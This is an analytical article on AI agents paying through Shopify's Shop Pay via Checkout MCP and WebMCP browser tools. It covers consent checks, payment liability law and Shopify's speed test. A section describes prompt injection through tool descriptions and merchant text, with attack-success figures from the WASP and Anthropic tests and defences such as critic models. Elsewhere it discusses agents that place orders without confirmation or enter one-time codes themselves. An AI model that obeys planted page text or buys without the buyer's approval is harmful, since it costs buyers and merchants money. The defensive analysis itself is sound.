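Shop Pay itself could require another registration. Shopify's *Shop Pay Platform Config* (2026), which belongs to the January version, requires every platform to supply an ID, which it gets by registering its agent for Shop Pay. The August specification's example omits this ID. But the developer who started *Looking for Shop Pay delegated payment client_id for UCP*, a thread active in early October, still needed one, and Shopify's support staff had said that self-service registration wasn't open. Later that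 month, developers on Shopify's forum reported "access denied" errors when they asked for permission to use a buyer's wallet.

Switching to another payment method didn't solve the problem. Glance, which runs a shopping agent on Android lock screens, tried a Shopify-issued card token and a Google Pay credential, and Shopify refused both. Gratos had hoped to use card tokens from an outside provider, but Shopify's card handler accepts only tokens that Shopify issues. In India, the shopping app STAASH found that two of its merchants offered agents only card payments and Google Pay. Those merchants used Razorpay and Cashfree to process payments, and neither company had a UCP handler.

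These accounts come from developers who had trouble, so they can't show how many approved agents were completing purchases without problems. But the explanation of the refusals is well supported, since it comes from Shopify's staff and matches the company's documentation. Shopify had a plausible reason for caution, because an agent that can charge a wallet can do more damage than one that only fills a cart. Still, Gratos got no further than the others, even though it wanted the buyer to approve each order, which is a fairly cautious arrangement.

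Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* recommends Checkout MCP over the browser tools the company released on 28 September, because a server can manage the checkout without depending on the buyer's browser. For most developers, though, Checkout MCP still sent the buyer to a browser to pay. In Peter_Amadon's thread, CartAI said it was already placing Shopify orders through browser agents and wanted to "graduate" to the server route if Shopify allowed it.

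Individuals had more freedom than companies. The Shop skill lets a person connect their own agent, give it a budget and have it place orders at stores that accept payment this way. Shopify's terms restrict the skill to personal use, so a company can't build a shopping service on it or use it to collect data from several people's accounts.

### The agreement to bring Shop Pay to Muse

Meta had an easier path than the developers on the forum. Under a deal with Shopify of 21 September 2026, Meta's agent, Muse, was to offer payment with Shop Pay. News that Amazon had blocked Muse had broken the day before. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Muse would be able to make purchases on all Shopify stores. According to Albu, neither company disclosed the financial terms or said when the option would reach all Muse users.

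The companies had already given different accounts of the timing when Muse launched earlier that month. Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* notes that Shopify described paying with Shop Pay in Muse as available, while Meta listed it as coming soon. Meta's account looks more accurate, because on 1 October Kitson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, still described purchases at Shopify stores as a future feature.

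Merchants' products reached Muse sooner. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) reported that a default setting shared eligible Shopify stores' products with Meta on launch day. Merchants chose separately whether to offer direct checkout, according to Vaizle, so the agent could not necessarily pay in Muse for a product that appeared there.

Muse could already pay with Link, which Stripe said more than a million businesses accepted. Shop Pay would let buyers use the cards and addresses they had saved with Shopify.

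The best public evidence on how Muse would connect to Shop Pay comes from Kaziukėnas, who read the app's code on launch day. PPC Land reports that he found Muse's mode for Shopify stores exchanges data directly with other servers and does not operate the store's web page. He thought it was "most likely" Shop Pay over UCP, but this was an informed guess made almost two weeks before the deal, and Meta may have changed the design since. If he was right, Muse would need the same permission to complete checkouts that Shopify had refused to developers on its forum.

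## How a browser agent pays with Shop Pay, step by step: the release of 28 September 2026

An agent in the buyer's browser works within the buyer's own login, so it doesn't need the permission that Shopify grants server agents case by case. Shopify gave browser agents tools first on the storefront and then at the checkout.

### The storefront tools of August 2026

The first tools appeared on live stores before Shopify announced them. In July 2026, nekuda reported in *🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP* that it had found the same ten tools on every page of the stores it had examined. Shopify announced the tools on 5 August in *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026), with an effective date of 21 August.

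An agent could use four of the tools to search the store, browse its collections, get a product's price and stock, or open a product page with a particular version selected, such as the red kettle. Three others let it read, change or empty the cart. One answered questions about the store's policies, and another opened the buyer's order history. The last, proceed_to_checkout, took the buyer to the checkout page. None of the tools could enter an address or pay, so the agent had to leave those steps to the buyer or go back to clicking and typing.

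Every store that uses Liquid, the template language behind Shopify's standard themes, got the tools without its owner installing anything. Stores built with Hydrogen, Shopify's toolkit for developers who write their own storefronts, at first got them only in a preview version. Shopify says Hydrogen developers can turn the tools off with a setting. That setting probably doesn't affect the checkout, which registers its own tools. McSaveney found no documented way for a merchant to turn off the checkout's tools.

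The cart tools run the same functions that a store's apps use. If the store normally slides open a panel when someone adds a product, the panel also opens when the agent adds one, and the buyer sees it.

Shopify later changed how the cart tools work. In the version that Shopify's *WebMCP tools* describes, an agent could send an ambiguous request to update_cart and get back a list of options. By late November the agent had to send the complete list of items and quantities, and the tool made the cart match it. To add a teapot to a cart with a kettle in it, an agent must therefore list both, or the tool will remove the kettle.

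This could cause trouble when the buyer and the agent are using the same cart. If the buyer adds a mug while the agent is looking at teapots, the agent's earlier list won't include the mug, and sending that list would remove it from the cart. To prevent this, update_cart changes nothing if the buyer has altered the cart since the agent last read it. It returns the current cart, and the agent has to try again with a correct list.

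Shopify started cautiously, with tools for search and carts. The MACH Alliance, an industry group that promotes modular software for online retail, advised companies trying WebMCP to begin with low-risk tools such as product search and order status, and "nothing that moves money yet". Shopify added tools that move money just over five weeks after the storefront tools took effect.

### From the cart to the checkout page

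Suppose a buyer asks an agent to buy the $60 kettle, use a 10% discount code and send it to their home by the cheapest delivery, which costs $8. The discount takes off $6, so the order comes to $62 before tax.

The agent finds the kettle, puts it in the cart and calls proceed_to_checkout. The tool checks that the cart isn't empty and takes the tab to the checkout page. The storefront tools are no longer available there, so the agent has to ask the browser for a new list of tools. The browser signals when the list changes, and Shopify advises agents to watch for that signal.

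On the checkout page, the agent finds the tools get_checkout, update_checkout and complete_checkout. Stores with an online storefront also provide navigate_to_storefront, which takes the tab back to the shop. In a three-page checkout, navigate_checkout moves the buyer forward or back a step. If the page has no checkout tools, the agent should leave the buyer to finish on the page.

The agent identifies each tool by its name, its window and its origin (the web address it comes from). The name alone might not be safe, because a page can contain frames from other sites, and one of those could register a tool also called complete_checkout. Checking the origin lets the agent choose the store's own tool.

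The browser tools act on the checkout in the open tab, so the agent doesn't have to send a checkout ID with each request, as a server agent does. But if the buyer has checkouts from two kettle shops open, the agent has to make sure it is working in the right tab.

### Filling in the checkout

The agent first calls get_checkout, which returns the current state of the order as a UCP checkout. For the kettle, the agent might see a total of $60, a status of "incomplete" and a message that the delivery address is missing. If the buyer is already logged in to Shop Pay, the checkout may already include their saved address.

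The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* (2026) instructs agents to fix the errors they can before handing the checkout over to the buyer. If the postcode is missing and the store also requires the buyer to review something, the agent should fill in the postcode first so that the buyer has to step in only once.

With update_checkout, the agent can set the buyer's contact details, the delivery address and method, discount codes and payment. The kettle order might go like this, with illustrative figures:

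| Tool | What the agent sends or reads | Total |
|---|---|---|
| get_checkout | One kettle; no address yet | $60 |
| update_checkout | The buyer's email and home address; the response lists delivery options | $60 |
| update_checkout | Standard delivery at $8 | $68 |
| update_checkout | The 10% code, worth $6 | $62 |
| update_checkout | A payment method saved in Shop Pay | $62 |
| complete_checkout | The order, once the buyer agrees | $62 |
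| get_checkout | The receipt | $62 |

An agent could send several of these changes together, but it can't choose a delivery option until it knows which ones the store offers for the delivery address. An order without a saved address therefore takes at least two updates. It also makes sense to leave payment until last, since the available payment methods may change before then.

The store's normal rules apply to every update. According to Shopify, the checkout validates the agent's changes in the buyer's own session and shows them on the page. A buyer watching will see the total rise to $68 when the agent picks delivery and fall to $62 when it enters the code. An expired code should fail as it would if the buyer had typed it.

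As on the server route, an update replaces existing details. If the buyer had already entered a code for free delivery, an agent that sent only the 10% code would probably remove the delivery code. To keep both discounts, the agent would have to send both codes, and the store might not allow the combination.

Some orders need information that an ordinary checkout form has no box for. Parcels to South Korea, for example, require the recipient's personal customs code. Shopify handles these cases with what it calls declared fields. The agent reads a description of the missing information, asks the buyer for it and submits the answer with the next update.

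The agent can't change the order's contents on the checkout page. If it tries to change one kettle to two, update_checkout ignores that part of the request, so the agent needs to read the response or it may tell the buyer that two kettles are on the way. To buy a second kettle, it has to return to the storefront, update the cart and go to the checkout again. Because the agent can still change the cart this way, a buyer who approved it some time ago should still check the final order.

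The responses can also contain text from the merchant or other companies, such as a product description, so prompt injection is a risk here too. Shopify warns developers to treat such text as information, never as a command, but each developer has to build that protection into the agent.

### Paying with a method saved in Shop Pay

If the buyer is logged in, the agent selects one of the payment methods saved in Shop Pay and sends that choice through update_checkout. The agent doesn't send a card number. The payment then goes through as if the buyer had pressed the button.

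McSaveney reports that agents can't use the tools to add a new card. A buyer whose saved card has expired has to enter another one on the page. In theory, an agent that can also click and type could fill in the card form itself, using a number the buyer had put in the chat. Shopify instructs agents not to get around the tools by operating the page's controls, but whether an agent follows that instruction depends on its developer.

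The agent probably sees the card's brand and last four digits, since Shopify shows them on the server route and both routes use the same checkout format. These details are enough to tell a personal card from a work card.

However, an agent working in a live tab can still have access to cookies, session information and whatever else is on the page, as Search Engine Journal points out. With that access, the buyer doesn't need to log in separately, but the agent is operating inside an account that is already open. If the agent takes screenshots as well as calling tools, it might also see a new card number while the buyer is typing it.

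On this route, the buyer's login takes the place of a Shop Token, which does not appear to pass through the agent. In its guide to the two routes, Shopify directs developers to the Shop Pay token procedure only for Checkout MCP. Shopify may still use a similar credential between its own systems after the agent makes its choice, but the agent wouldn't have to handle it.

Delegated budgets also apply only to the server route, so a buyer who has set one in the Shop app should still expect the browser agent to ask before placing each order.

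### When the buyer has to take over

If the buyer is already logged in and the bank approves the charge without a check, the buyer only has to agree to the purchase, but other purchases require more from the buyer.

A buyer who isn't logged in to Shop Pay has to log in on the checkout page, usually by entering a one-time code. The agent waits, refreshes its list of tools and calls get_checkout again. It should check for changes, because the wallet may have replaced the address the agent entered with a saved one, and that could change the delivery price.

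The agent hands the checkout over to the buyer in the same tab. The cart, address and discount are already on the screen, and the buyer only has to complete the steps the agent couldn't.

Shoppers can also check out as guests, without Shop Pay. According to McSaveney, the agent provides a billing address and the shopper then picks the payment method. The new tools make filling in forms faster, but someone still has to be at the screen to enter a card or log in to another wallet, so payment works much as it did with Operator.

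If the bank requires a 3-D Secure check, the buyer completes that from the checkout page too. The agent then reads the checkout again to see the result. If the check succeeded, the buyer should have a receipt. If it failed, the kettle is still unpaid for, and the buyer may have to choose another card.

These steps are easier when the browser runs on the buyer's own computer, because a new cloud browser won't have the buyer's Shop Pay login. With a cloud browser, the agent's developer also has to give the buyer a way to see and use the remote page, or nobody can complete the login or the bank's check.

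Merchants can add their own steps by installing checkout apps. A wine shop, for instance, might ask customers to confirm their age. The agent's tools don't cover what these apps add to the page, so the buyer has to complete those steps, even if the agent can fill in every standard field.

### Placing the order

Once the checkout has everything it needs, the agent should show the buyer the items and the total and ask permission to place the order. Shopify gives this instruction to developers, who are responsible for making their agents follow it. If the buyer agrees to pay $62, the agent calls complete_checkout.

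The call attempts to place the order, but it can fail, for example because the bank declines the card or another customer has bought the last kettle. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a status of "completed" means the store has accepted the order, and "complete in progress" means the store is still processing it. An agent should therefore tell the buyer that the kettle is on its way only after it has seen "completed" or a receipt.

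A successful order can also look like a failed one. After payment, the browser moves to the store's Thank you page. If the page changes before the tool returns its result, the agent gets null, an empty value. An agent that mistakes this for an error and starts again could place a second order.

The agent should call get_checkout before trying anything else. On the Thank you page, this tool returns the order's receipt, so the agent can check that the buyer has paid $62 for one kettle. If the tab is still on the checkout page, it shows what is blocking the purchase.

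The browser tools can't cancel a checkout. If the buyer decides against the kettle before paying, the agent can return to the storefront or leave the page. Once the buyer has placed the order, the agent can open the buyer's order history from the storefront to check the order's status and tracking, though the buyer may have to log in to the store first. The merchant handles any refund or cancellation after that point.

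### Where the tools work

The tools work only in Chromium-based browsers, and Google is still testing WebMCP in Chrome. From Chrome 149 onwards, websites can join an origin trial (Chrome for Developers, 2026), which lets them use the unfinished feature with ordinary visitors while Google can still change or withdraw it. Developers can also turn on WebMCP in their own copy of Chrome to see which tools a page offers.

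The buyer needs an agent as well as the right browser. When McSaveney wrote in mid-October, Google's own agent, auto browse, was available only to paying subscribers in the United States and India. Chrome users elsewhere could visit a Shopify store with all the tools in place but had no Google agent to call them.

The agent's browser should also sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, the only authentication that Shopify lists for Checkout WebMCP.

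The rules for three-page checkouts seem to have changed during the autumn. In October, McSaveney reported that the tools appeared on these older checkouts only when the shopper used Shop Pay. In November, Shopify listed navigate_checkout as a tool for moving between the three pages and did not include three-page checkouts in its list of exclusions. Shopify still limits the tool to "eligible" pages, so some restrictions may remain.

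The tools are not available in business-to-business checkout, where a company buys through an account that may have its own prices and payment terms. They are also not available in any checkout that appears inside an app, whether through Shopify's embedded checkout or its software kits for mobile apps, or when an order includes goods from another shop.

The other exclusions concern orders that don't start from a normal cart. A merchant can write up a draft order, perhaps after agreeing a price over the phone, and send the customer a link to pay. Merchants can also edit an existing order or ask for money that a customer still owes. In all these cases, the agent has to ask the buyer to complete the checkout on the page.

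Despite these exclusions, an agent can pay for ordinary retail purchases on a store's own website, which is the shopping most people would give it. The exclusion of checkout inside mobile apps probably affects individual buyers most.

### Why Shopify still recommends Checkout MCP

Shopify advises developers to use Checkout WebMCP only if their agent is already running in the buyer's browser, and recommends Checkout MCP to everyone else.

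| | Checkout MCP | Checkout WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | On its own server | On the checkout page in the buyer's browser |
| Starting a checkout | The agent creates one, and can have several | The agent uses the one in the open tab |
| Changing the items | Possible during checkout | Only by going back to the storefront |
| Identification | An access token or a signed request | Web Bot Auth |
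| Shop Pay | A Shop Token | The buyer's login on the page |
| When the buyer has to act | The agent sends a link | The buyer uses the same tab |
| Cancelling the checkout | The agent can cancel it | No tool for this |

The server route has advantages for a company building a shopping service. Its agent can work for someone using Safari or a chat app on a phone, prepare orders at several stores without opening tabs, and keep its progress if the buyer closes the browser. The company also doesn't have to rely on an unfinished web standard.

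Companies that earn a commission or want to prove how many sales they generate have another reason to prefer running their agent on a server. A server agent can add tracking labels to the link it gives the buyer, as a Shopify developer tutorial shows, and the merchant can then see where the customer came from. In the browser, update_checkout ignores any attribution the agent sends, so a company can't use this tool to claim credit for a sale, even if its agent found the product.

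Shopify's recommendation makes less sense for a developer whose main aim is to complete purchases. Most server agents still lack permission to place an order, but a browser agent can place one at any eligible checkout once the buyer agrees. This may be because a browser agent poses less risk, since it uses a page the buyer has open.

The two methods could also work together. Shopify's command-line tools have a setting that automatically opens the merchant's checkout in the buyer's browser when a server agent can't finish an order. If that browser has an agent that supports WebMCP and the checkout is eligible, the browser agent could in principle take over and pay with the buyer's saved card.

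## What the buyer confirms, and who checks it

Shopify requires a browser agent to "show the buyer the current order and total" and get permission before it places the order, according to the developer instructions that McSaveney quotes. Because the total has to be current, the agent should ask again if the buyer approves the kettle at $62 but the discount code then expires and the total goes back to $68.

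Shopify required human review well before it had checkout tools for agents. The requirement appears in a robots.txt warning that dates from July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents*. The warning ruled out "buy-for-me" agents and any other "end-to-end flow" without that review, but it let "legitimate integrators" build Shopify's checkout into their own apps, according to EMARKETER's *Shopify adds AI agent guardrails to protect its business model*. The 2026 tools still require human approval but let the agent place the order afterwards.

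### Who checks that the buyer said yes

In its list of tools, Shopify says only that complete_checkout places the order "after the buyer confirms it". Neither there nor in its guide to the two checkout routes does it mention a prompt on the checkout page that the agent can't answer, or any proof of the buyer's agreement that the agent has to send. The store most likely relies on the agent to get the buyer's confirmation. Shopify may have a check that it doesn't describe in these documents, but nothing it does describe would stop an agent from calling complete_checkout without asking anyone once the order is ready to place.

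A browser agent can place an order based on a conversation that Shopify can't see. Shopify is stricter with server agents and doesn't allow most of them to place orders. Shopify's guide describes the Checkout MCP tool of the same name as finalising a checkout "after the buyer completes payment on the storefront".

A merchant can also require the buyer to review particular orders. The Universal Commerce Protocol has an error type for this, "requires_buyer_review", which means the buyer must review and authorise the order on the merchant's page. In an example from a newer version of the protocol, a checkout has an invalid phone number, a delivery slot to arrange and a total high enough to need a review. The agent can correct the phone number but must leave the other two to the buyer. This is a firmer check than asking the agent, but it applies only when the merchant wants a review.

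A tool could also have the browser get the user's confirmation, for example before a purchase. In February 2026, *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) described a draft command for this called requestUserInteraction. The group that writes the specification was still working on the design in June. Minutes from the W3C (2026) record a proposal to replace the command with requestUserInput, partly so that agents outside a browser could use it too.

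A simpler option is to label the tool itself. Google (2026) advises websites to mark a tool as consequential if it does something significant, such as booking travel or transferring money, "so the agent or browser can request user confirmation". The label doesn't force either to ask. Placing an order clearly fits Google's description, but Shopify's list of tools doesn't show whether complete_checkout has the label.

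No standards body could compel browsers to show a prompt. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft that is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C standards track. Apple's WebKit team, which builds Safari's engine, opposes the proposal, citing concerns that include privacy and security, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*.

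That leaves the agent's developer to check, and the large developers have rules for purchases. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI runs a safety review on every call ChatGPT makes to a website's tools, and applies its standard rules to purchases, messages, deletions and permission changes. Google said in December 2025 that its Chrome agent would ask before completing a purchase. Anthropic said the same about its Chrome extension when it began testing in August 2025. A buyer using one of these products therefore has a reasonable chance of seeing a confirmation prompt. A small developer's agent can call the same Shopify tools, and its buyers rely on that developer to have followed the instructions.

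Shopify uses a different arrangement in Shop MCP, a service it opened on 13 October 2026 for agents that search products across its merchants' stores. According to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026), the agent builds a cart and opens the checkout at the merchant's store, but the order can't go through until the shopper approves the amount and payment method. Shoppers can use Shop MCP without signing in, but they must sign in to use Shop Pay or a saved address.

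### Prompt injection

An honest, well-built agent can still ask the buyer the wrong question if a web page misleads it. A language model receives the buyer's request, the developer's rules and the page's text as one sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from content. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting instructions where the agent will read them, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the buyer.

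Google (2026) warns developers whose agents use WebMCP that such instructions can appear in two places. A malicious website can put them in a tool's name or description. An honest website's tool can also return them in its data, which may include text from outsiders, such as customer comments.

On Shopify stores, the tools' descriptions are probably less dangerous than their responses. Shopify writes the descriptions and supplies the same ones to every store, but the responses are harder to control because they include text from millions of merchants. Shopify requires developers to treat this text as data, so an agent can learn from a product description that a kettle holds 1.7 litres, but the description shouldn't determine where the agent sends the kettle. Shopify can't make a model follow this distinction, and Google considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model.

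In 2025, researchers at Meta tested how often web agents followed instructions that an attacker had planted in web pages. In their benchmark, WASP, agents did ordinary tasks on working copies of a code-hosting site and a discussion forum. Depending on the model and the set-up, agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, but they achieved the attacker's whole goal in at most 17%. The researchers attributed much of that gap to the agents' limited ability to finish complicated tasks. That limitation is poor protection, because agents have since become much better at finishing tasks.

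Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack before letting customers try it. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a more persistent simulated attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and said that this was still a meaningful risk.

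Neither group tested Shopify's checkout tools, and developers have since replaced the models involved, so buyers can't use these figures to estimate how likely a bad order is today. The trend in Anthropic's results is encouraging, but a 1% success rate would still be enough for an attacker whose text reaches thousands of agents, since the attacker doesn't need to fool any particular one.

Because the model can't be made safe, Google recommends protections around it. Developers can limit which websites an agent may visit during a task, so that it reads less hostile text. They can clearly mark outside text before the model reads it, or scan that text for hidden instructions. They can also have a second model, called a critic, compare each planned tool call with the user's request. The critic usually doesn't receive the web page, so text on the page can't mislead it directly.

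However, a critic that sees only the name and inputs of complete_checkout may not be able to tell that an order is going to the wrong address, because the tool acts on whatever order is open in the tab. The developer would also have to give the critic the checkout details.

Google also recommends asking the user to confirm actions, and it classes this as a protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. That is true only if ordinary program code produces the confirmation, for example by copying the items, address and total directly from get_checkout into a fixed box with a button. If the model writes the question and has been misled, it can describe the purchase wrongly, and the buyer's approval then gives little protection.

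### Three kinds of consent compared

A buyer can agree to a Shop Pay purchase through an agent in three ways. With a browser agent, the agent reports that the buyer said yes. On the server route, the buyer can either confirm the order in the Shop Pay wallet or set a budget and let the agent spend it.

| | The agent reports a yes | The buyer confirms in the wallet | The buyer has set a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
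| What is checked against the buyer's decision | Nothing, as far as Shopify's documents show | Checkout ID, currency, destination, total and payment instrument | The amount left in the budget |
| Who checks it | The agent | Shop Pay | Presumably Shop Pay |
| The agent misstates the total | The buyer can see the true total on the page, but has to look | The buyer can see the true total in the wallet | The order goes through if it is within the budget |
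| The total changes after the yes | The agent should ask again | Shop Pay refuses the payment | The order goes through if it is within the budget |
| Text on a page misleads the agent | The buyer has to notice the mistake | The buyer has to notice the mistake, but the agent can't change the destination or total afterwards | The budget limits the loss |

Suppose the agent tells the buyer in the chat that the kettle costs $62, but it has picked express delivery and the real total is $75. The checkout page in the browser shows $75, but a buyer who reads only the chat will miss it and pay $13 too much. A buyer who confirms in the wallet has to approve the $75, because Shop Pay later checks that amount. A buyer who set a budget might not find out until the receipt arrives.

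If the agent's summary was right but the total changed afterwards, the wallet protects the buyer much better than the browser tools do, because Shopify refuses a wallet payment that no longer matches the confirmation. For the browser tools, Shopify doesn't describe any check that compares the amount the buyer agreed to with the amount the store charges, though it already uses a similar check to protect the cart from outdated requests. Shopify could fix this without adding a step for the buyer if complete_checkout required the agent to send the total the buyer approved, and the store rejected the request when its own total differed.

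Misleading text is harder to deal with because it can affect the order before the buyer reviews it. If a product page misleads the agent into choosing a $60 toaster the buyer didn't want, the wallet will still accept the buyer's approval because all the amounts match. Only the buyer can spot the mistake, so a confirmation that clearly names the item is much more useful than one that shows only a price.

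The budget limits how much an agent can spend on wrong purchases, though it doesn't prevent them. In Shopify's example, the agent has $401.36 left for the month, so a misled agent could spend up to that amount without asking. When a buyer answers yes in the browser, the only limit is what the card allows.

Shop Pay's payment approvals are probably closer to a confirmation in the wallet than to a budget, because the buyer approves a specific purchase. But Shopify lists its five checks only for tokens from the Shop Pay Element, so an approval may cover fewer details.

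### What the buyer can see, and what the bank can ask

A misled agent using the browser route can do fairly little once it reaches the checkout, even though this route looks weak in the comparison. The tools don't let the agent add items or enter a new card, and every change it makes appears on the page in front of the buyer.

The most serious change still possible is to the delivery address, which would send the kettle to a stranger. A thief would usually make more money by stealing a password, since changing the address yields only one parcel, which the merchant can trace, and works only if the buyer doesn't notice the new address on the checkout page or in the agent's summary.

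The agent can make a mistake in the chat, but the buyer can also check the checkout page, where the store calculates the total. Buyers had the same safeguard when they used Operator, and the new tools haven't taken it away.

How useful the buyer's confirmation is depends on whether the buyer looks at the order, and Shopify expects some agents to work mostly in the background. People hand over shopping to save time, and they save little if they check every line of every order. The checkout's speed also makes checking harder, because a buyer can follow an agent that types slowly into one box after another but is less likely to follow several structured updates that arrive within seconds.

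A 3-D Secure check comes from the bank and doesn't depend on the agent. The bank's message normally shows the store and the amount, so a buyer who expected to pay $62 has another chance to notice $75. The message won't show a wrong address or the toaster. Banks approve many payments without a check, particularly in the United States, where the law doesn't require one for ordinary online purchases.

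### Who pays under US law

If an order goes through without the buyer's approval, the buyer will probably ask their bank for the money back. In the United States, the buyer's rights depend on whether they paid by credit or debit card.

Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The card networks' policies often reduce that to zero. But the use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

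Unlike a thief with a stolen card number, an agent that the buyer asked to go shopping has some authority, and any dispute would be about how much. If the buyer asked for a kettle and the agent bought a $350 coffee machine, the buyer could argue that the agent had no authority to buy it. The bank could reply that the buyer had let the agent use a logged-in wallet, which made it look authorised. Keeping the coffee machine would weaken the buyer's case.

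Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, including charges for goods they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The buyer has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and can hold back the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. This may be easier for someone who has sent the coffee machine back, because they don't have to prove what the agent was allowed to do.

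Debit cards come under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A buyer whose card is stolen can lose up to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and generally up to $500 if they take longer. They can lose more if they don't report a charge within 60 days of the statement that shows it.

The protection largely disappears when the buyer gave someone the means to pay. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker use their card is fully liable if that person spends more than allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's payments are no longer authorised. If a court treated the agent like that family member, a buyer who paid by debit card could be liable for the whole $350.

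It isn't clear that a court would. Both regulations refer to a person who uses the card, and software isn't a person. A court might look to the company that runs the agent, or decide that the agent was only a tool and the buyer made the payment. The buyer also never handed over a card, since the browser agent picks one that Shop Pay has stored. Neither regulation has a rule for this.

Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. Congress didn't specify whether the agent's action is attributable to the buyer when someone else's text on a web page caused it.

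### Who pays under EU law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated it. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

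The same directive requires strong customer authentication for many online payments. The buyer must provide two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The bank must also tell the buyer the amount and who will receive it, and a change to either one cancels the approval. If the buyer approves €62 in a banking app, the store can't use that approval to take €75.

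This comes close to what Shop Pay checks in the wallet, except that the bank doesn't check the address. It therefore protects European buyers from a misstated or changed total even when they use the browser tools, which don't appear to include a check of their own. But banks can skip authentication for payments of up to €30, within certain limits, and for larger payments they judge low-risk. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

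The harder cases are payments that the buyer did authenticate. A buyer who approves €62 for a kettle and receives a toaster has probably authorised the payment, even though the agent misled them about what it was for. Under EU consumer law, buyers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return.

An agent that can read the buyer's messages could enter a one-time code by itself. The payment would look properly authenticated to the bank, which might then accuse the buyer of gross negligence. Gross negligence can make a payer liable for the whole loss. The directive dates from 2015, when lawmakers didn't have to decide whether a yes in a chat window is consent, or what happens when a customer lets software pass checks meant to identify the customer.

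### The merchant's exposure

When a bank refunds a buyer, it can often recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback. In an online sale, the merchant usually bears the loss if the cardholder denies making the purchase and the merchant can't show otherwise. The merchant loses the $62, usually pays a fee, and may not get the kettle back. If the buyer passed a 3-D Secure check, the card networks generally shift the cost of fraud to the bank that issued the card. This shift doesn't protect the merchant in disputes about missing or faulty products.

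When a browser agent places an order, the store may be able to show that the order came from the buyer's usual browser while the buyer was logged in to Shop Pay, and that the goods went to the buyer's home. A Web Bot Auth signature may also identify the company behind the agent. None of this proves that the buyer saw the total and agreed to it. If there is a record of the buyer's conversation with the agent, the agent's developer has it. Neither Shopify's tool list nor its guide to the checkout routes requires the developer to keep that record or give it to the merchant.

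The developer may also have caused the dispute, but it isn't a party to the card payment. The chargeback system can move the loss between the buyer, the bank and the merchant, but not to the developer, even if its agent misread a page. To recover the $62, the merchant would have to pursue the developer separately, probably without a contract between them, and that wouldn't be worth the trouble for a single kettle.

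A signed record of the buyer's approval would give the merchant evidence to show the bank. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to record what a buyer has authorised. UCP has an optional extension for mandates, but Shopify doesn't list them among the details a browser agent can submit at its checkout.

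## What Shopify's test of 120 checkouts shows

When Shopify released the checkout tools on 28 September, Gil Greenberg, a product manager on its agentic commerce team, shared the results of a test. Agents attempted 60 checkouts with the tools and 60 with browser automation. All 60 attempts with the tools succeeded, compared with 56 with browser automation, and an attempt took 10.3 seconds with the tools, compared with 27.4 seconds. Shopify repeated these figures on 1 December and said using the tools cost 58% less.

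### How Shopify ran the test

The agents bought from Shopify's own test shops, according to the Search Engine Journal coverage that McSaveney cites. He says Shopify is "marking its own homework", but finds the direction of the result believable. Test shops normally take simulated payments, so the agents probably didn't charge real cards or order real goods.

In its December summary of the results, Shopify doesn't name the AI model, describe the orders, explain the four failures or say how the agents paid. The tool attempts probably used a saved payment method such as Shop Pay, because the tools can't enter a new card and ten seconds leaves little time for a person to step in. With so little time, the test probably didn't include a real buyer reading and agreeing to the order either.

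The choice of model can matter more than the choice of tools. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), agents searched ordinary web pages for specific products. The average search took 92 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 624 seconds with GPT-5.

The program that runs the model matters too. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven of these programs on one software task. Two of them cost between a fifth and a twenty-eighth as much as the others. The agents also didn't always use the tools they had, and relied on them exclusively in only 6 of 21 runs. Shopify's comparison is fair if it used the same model and program on both sides, but another combination could give quite a different ratio.

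### How much faster, and how much more reliable

The tools were about 2.7 times as fast as browser automation and saved 17 seconds per checkout. Shopify doesn't say how much the times varied, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If browser automation's 27.4 seconds is an average, its times would need a standard deviation of more than a minute for chance alone to explain the gap.

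The four failures could have affected the ratio. If the average includes them and each one ran for two minutes before the agent gave up, the 56 successful attempts would have averaged about 21 seconds, and the tools would have been only twice as fast. If the agents failed early instead, the ratio for successful orders would be slightly above 2.7.

A 58% saving means browser automation cost about 2.4 times as much per attempt. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the saving per completed order was slightly larger, about 61%, because the buyer or the agent's developer also pays for the failures.

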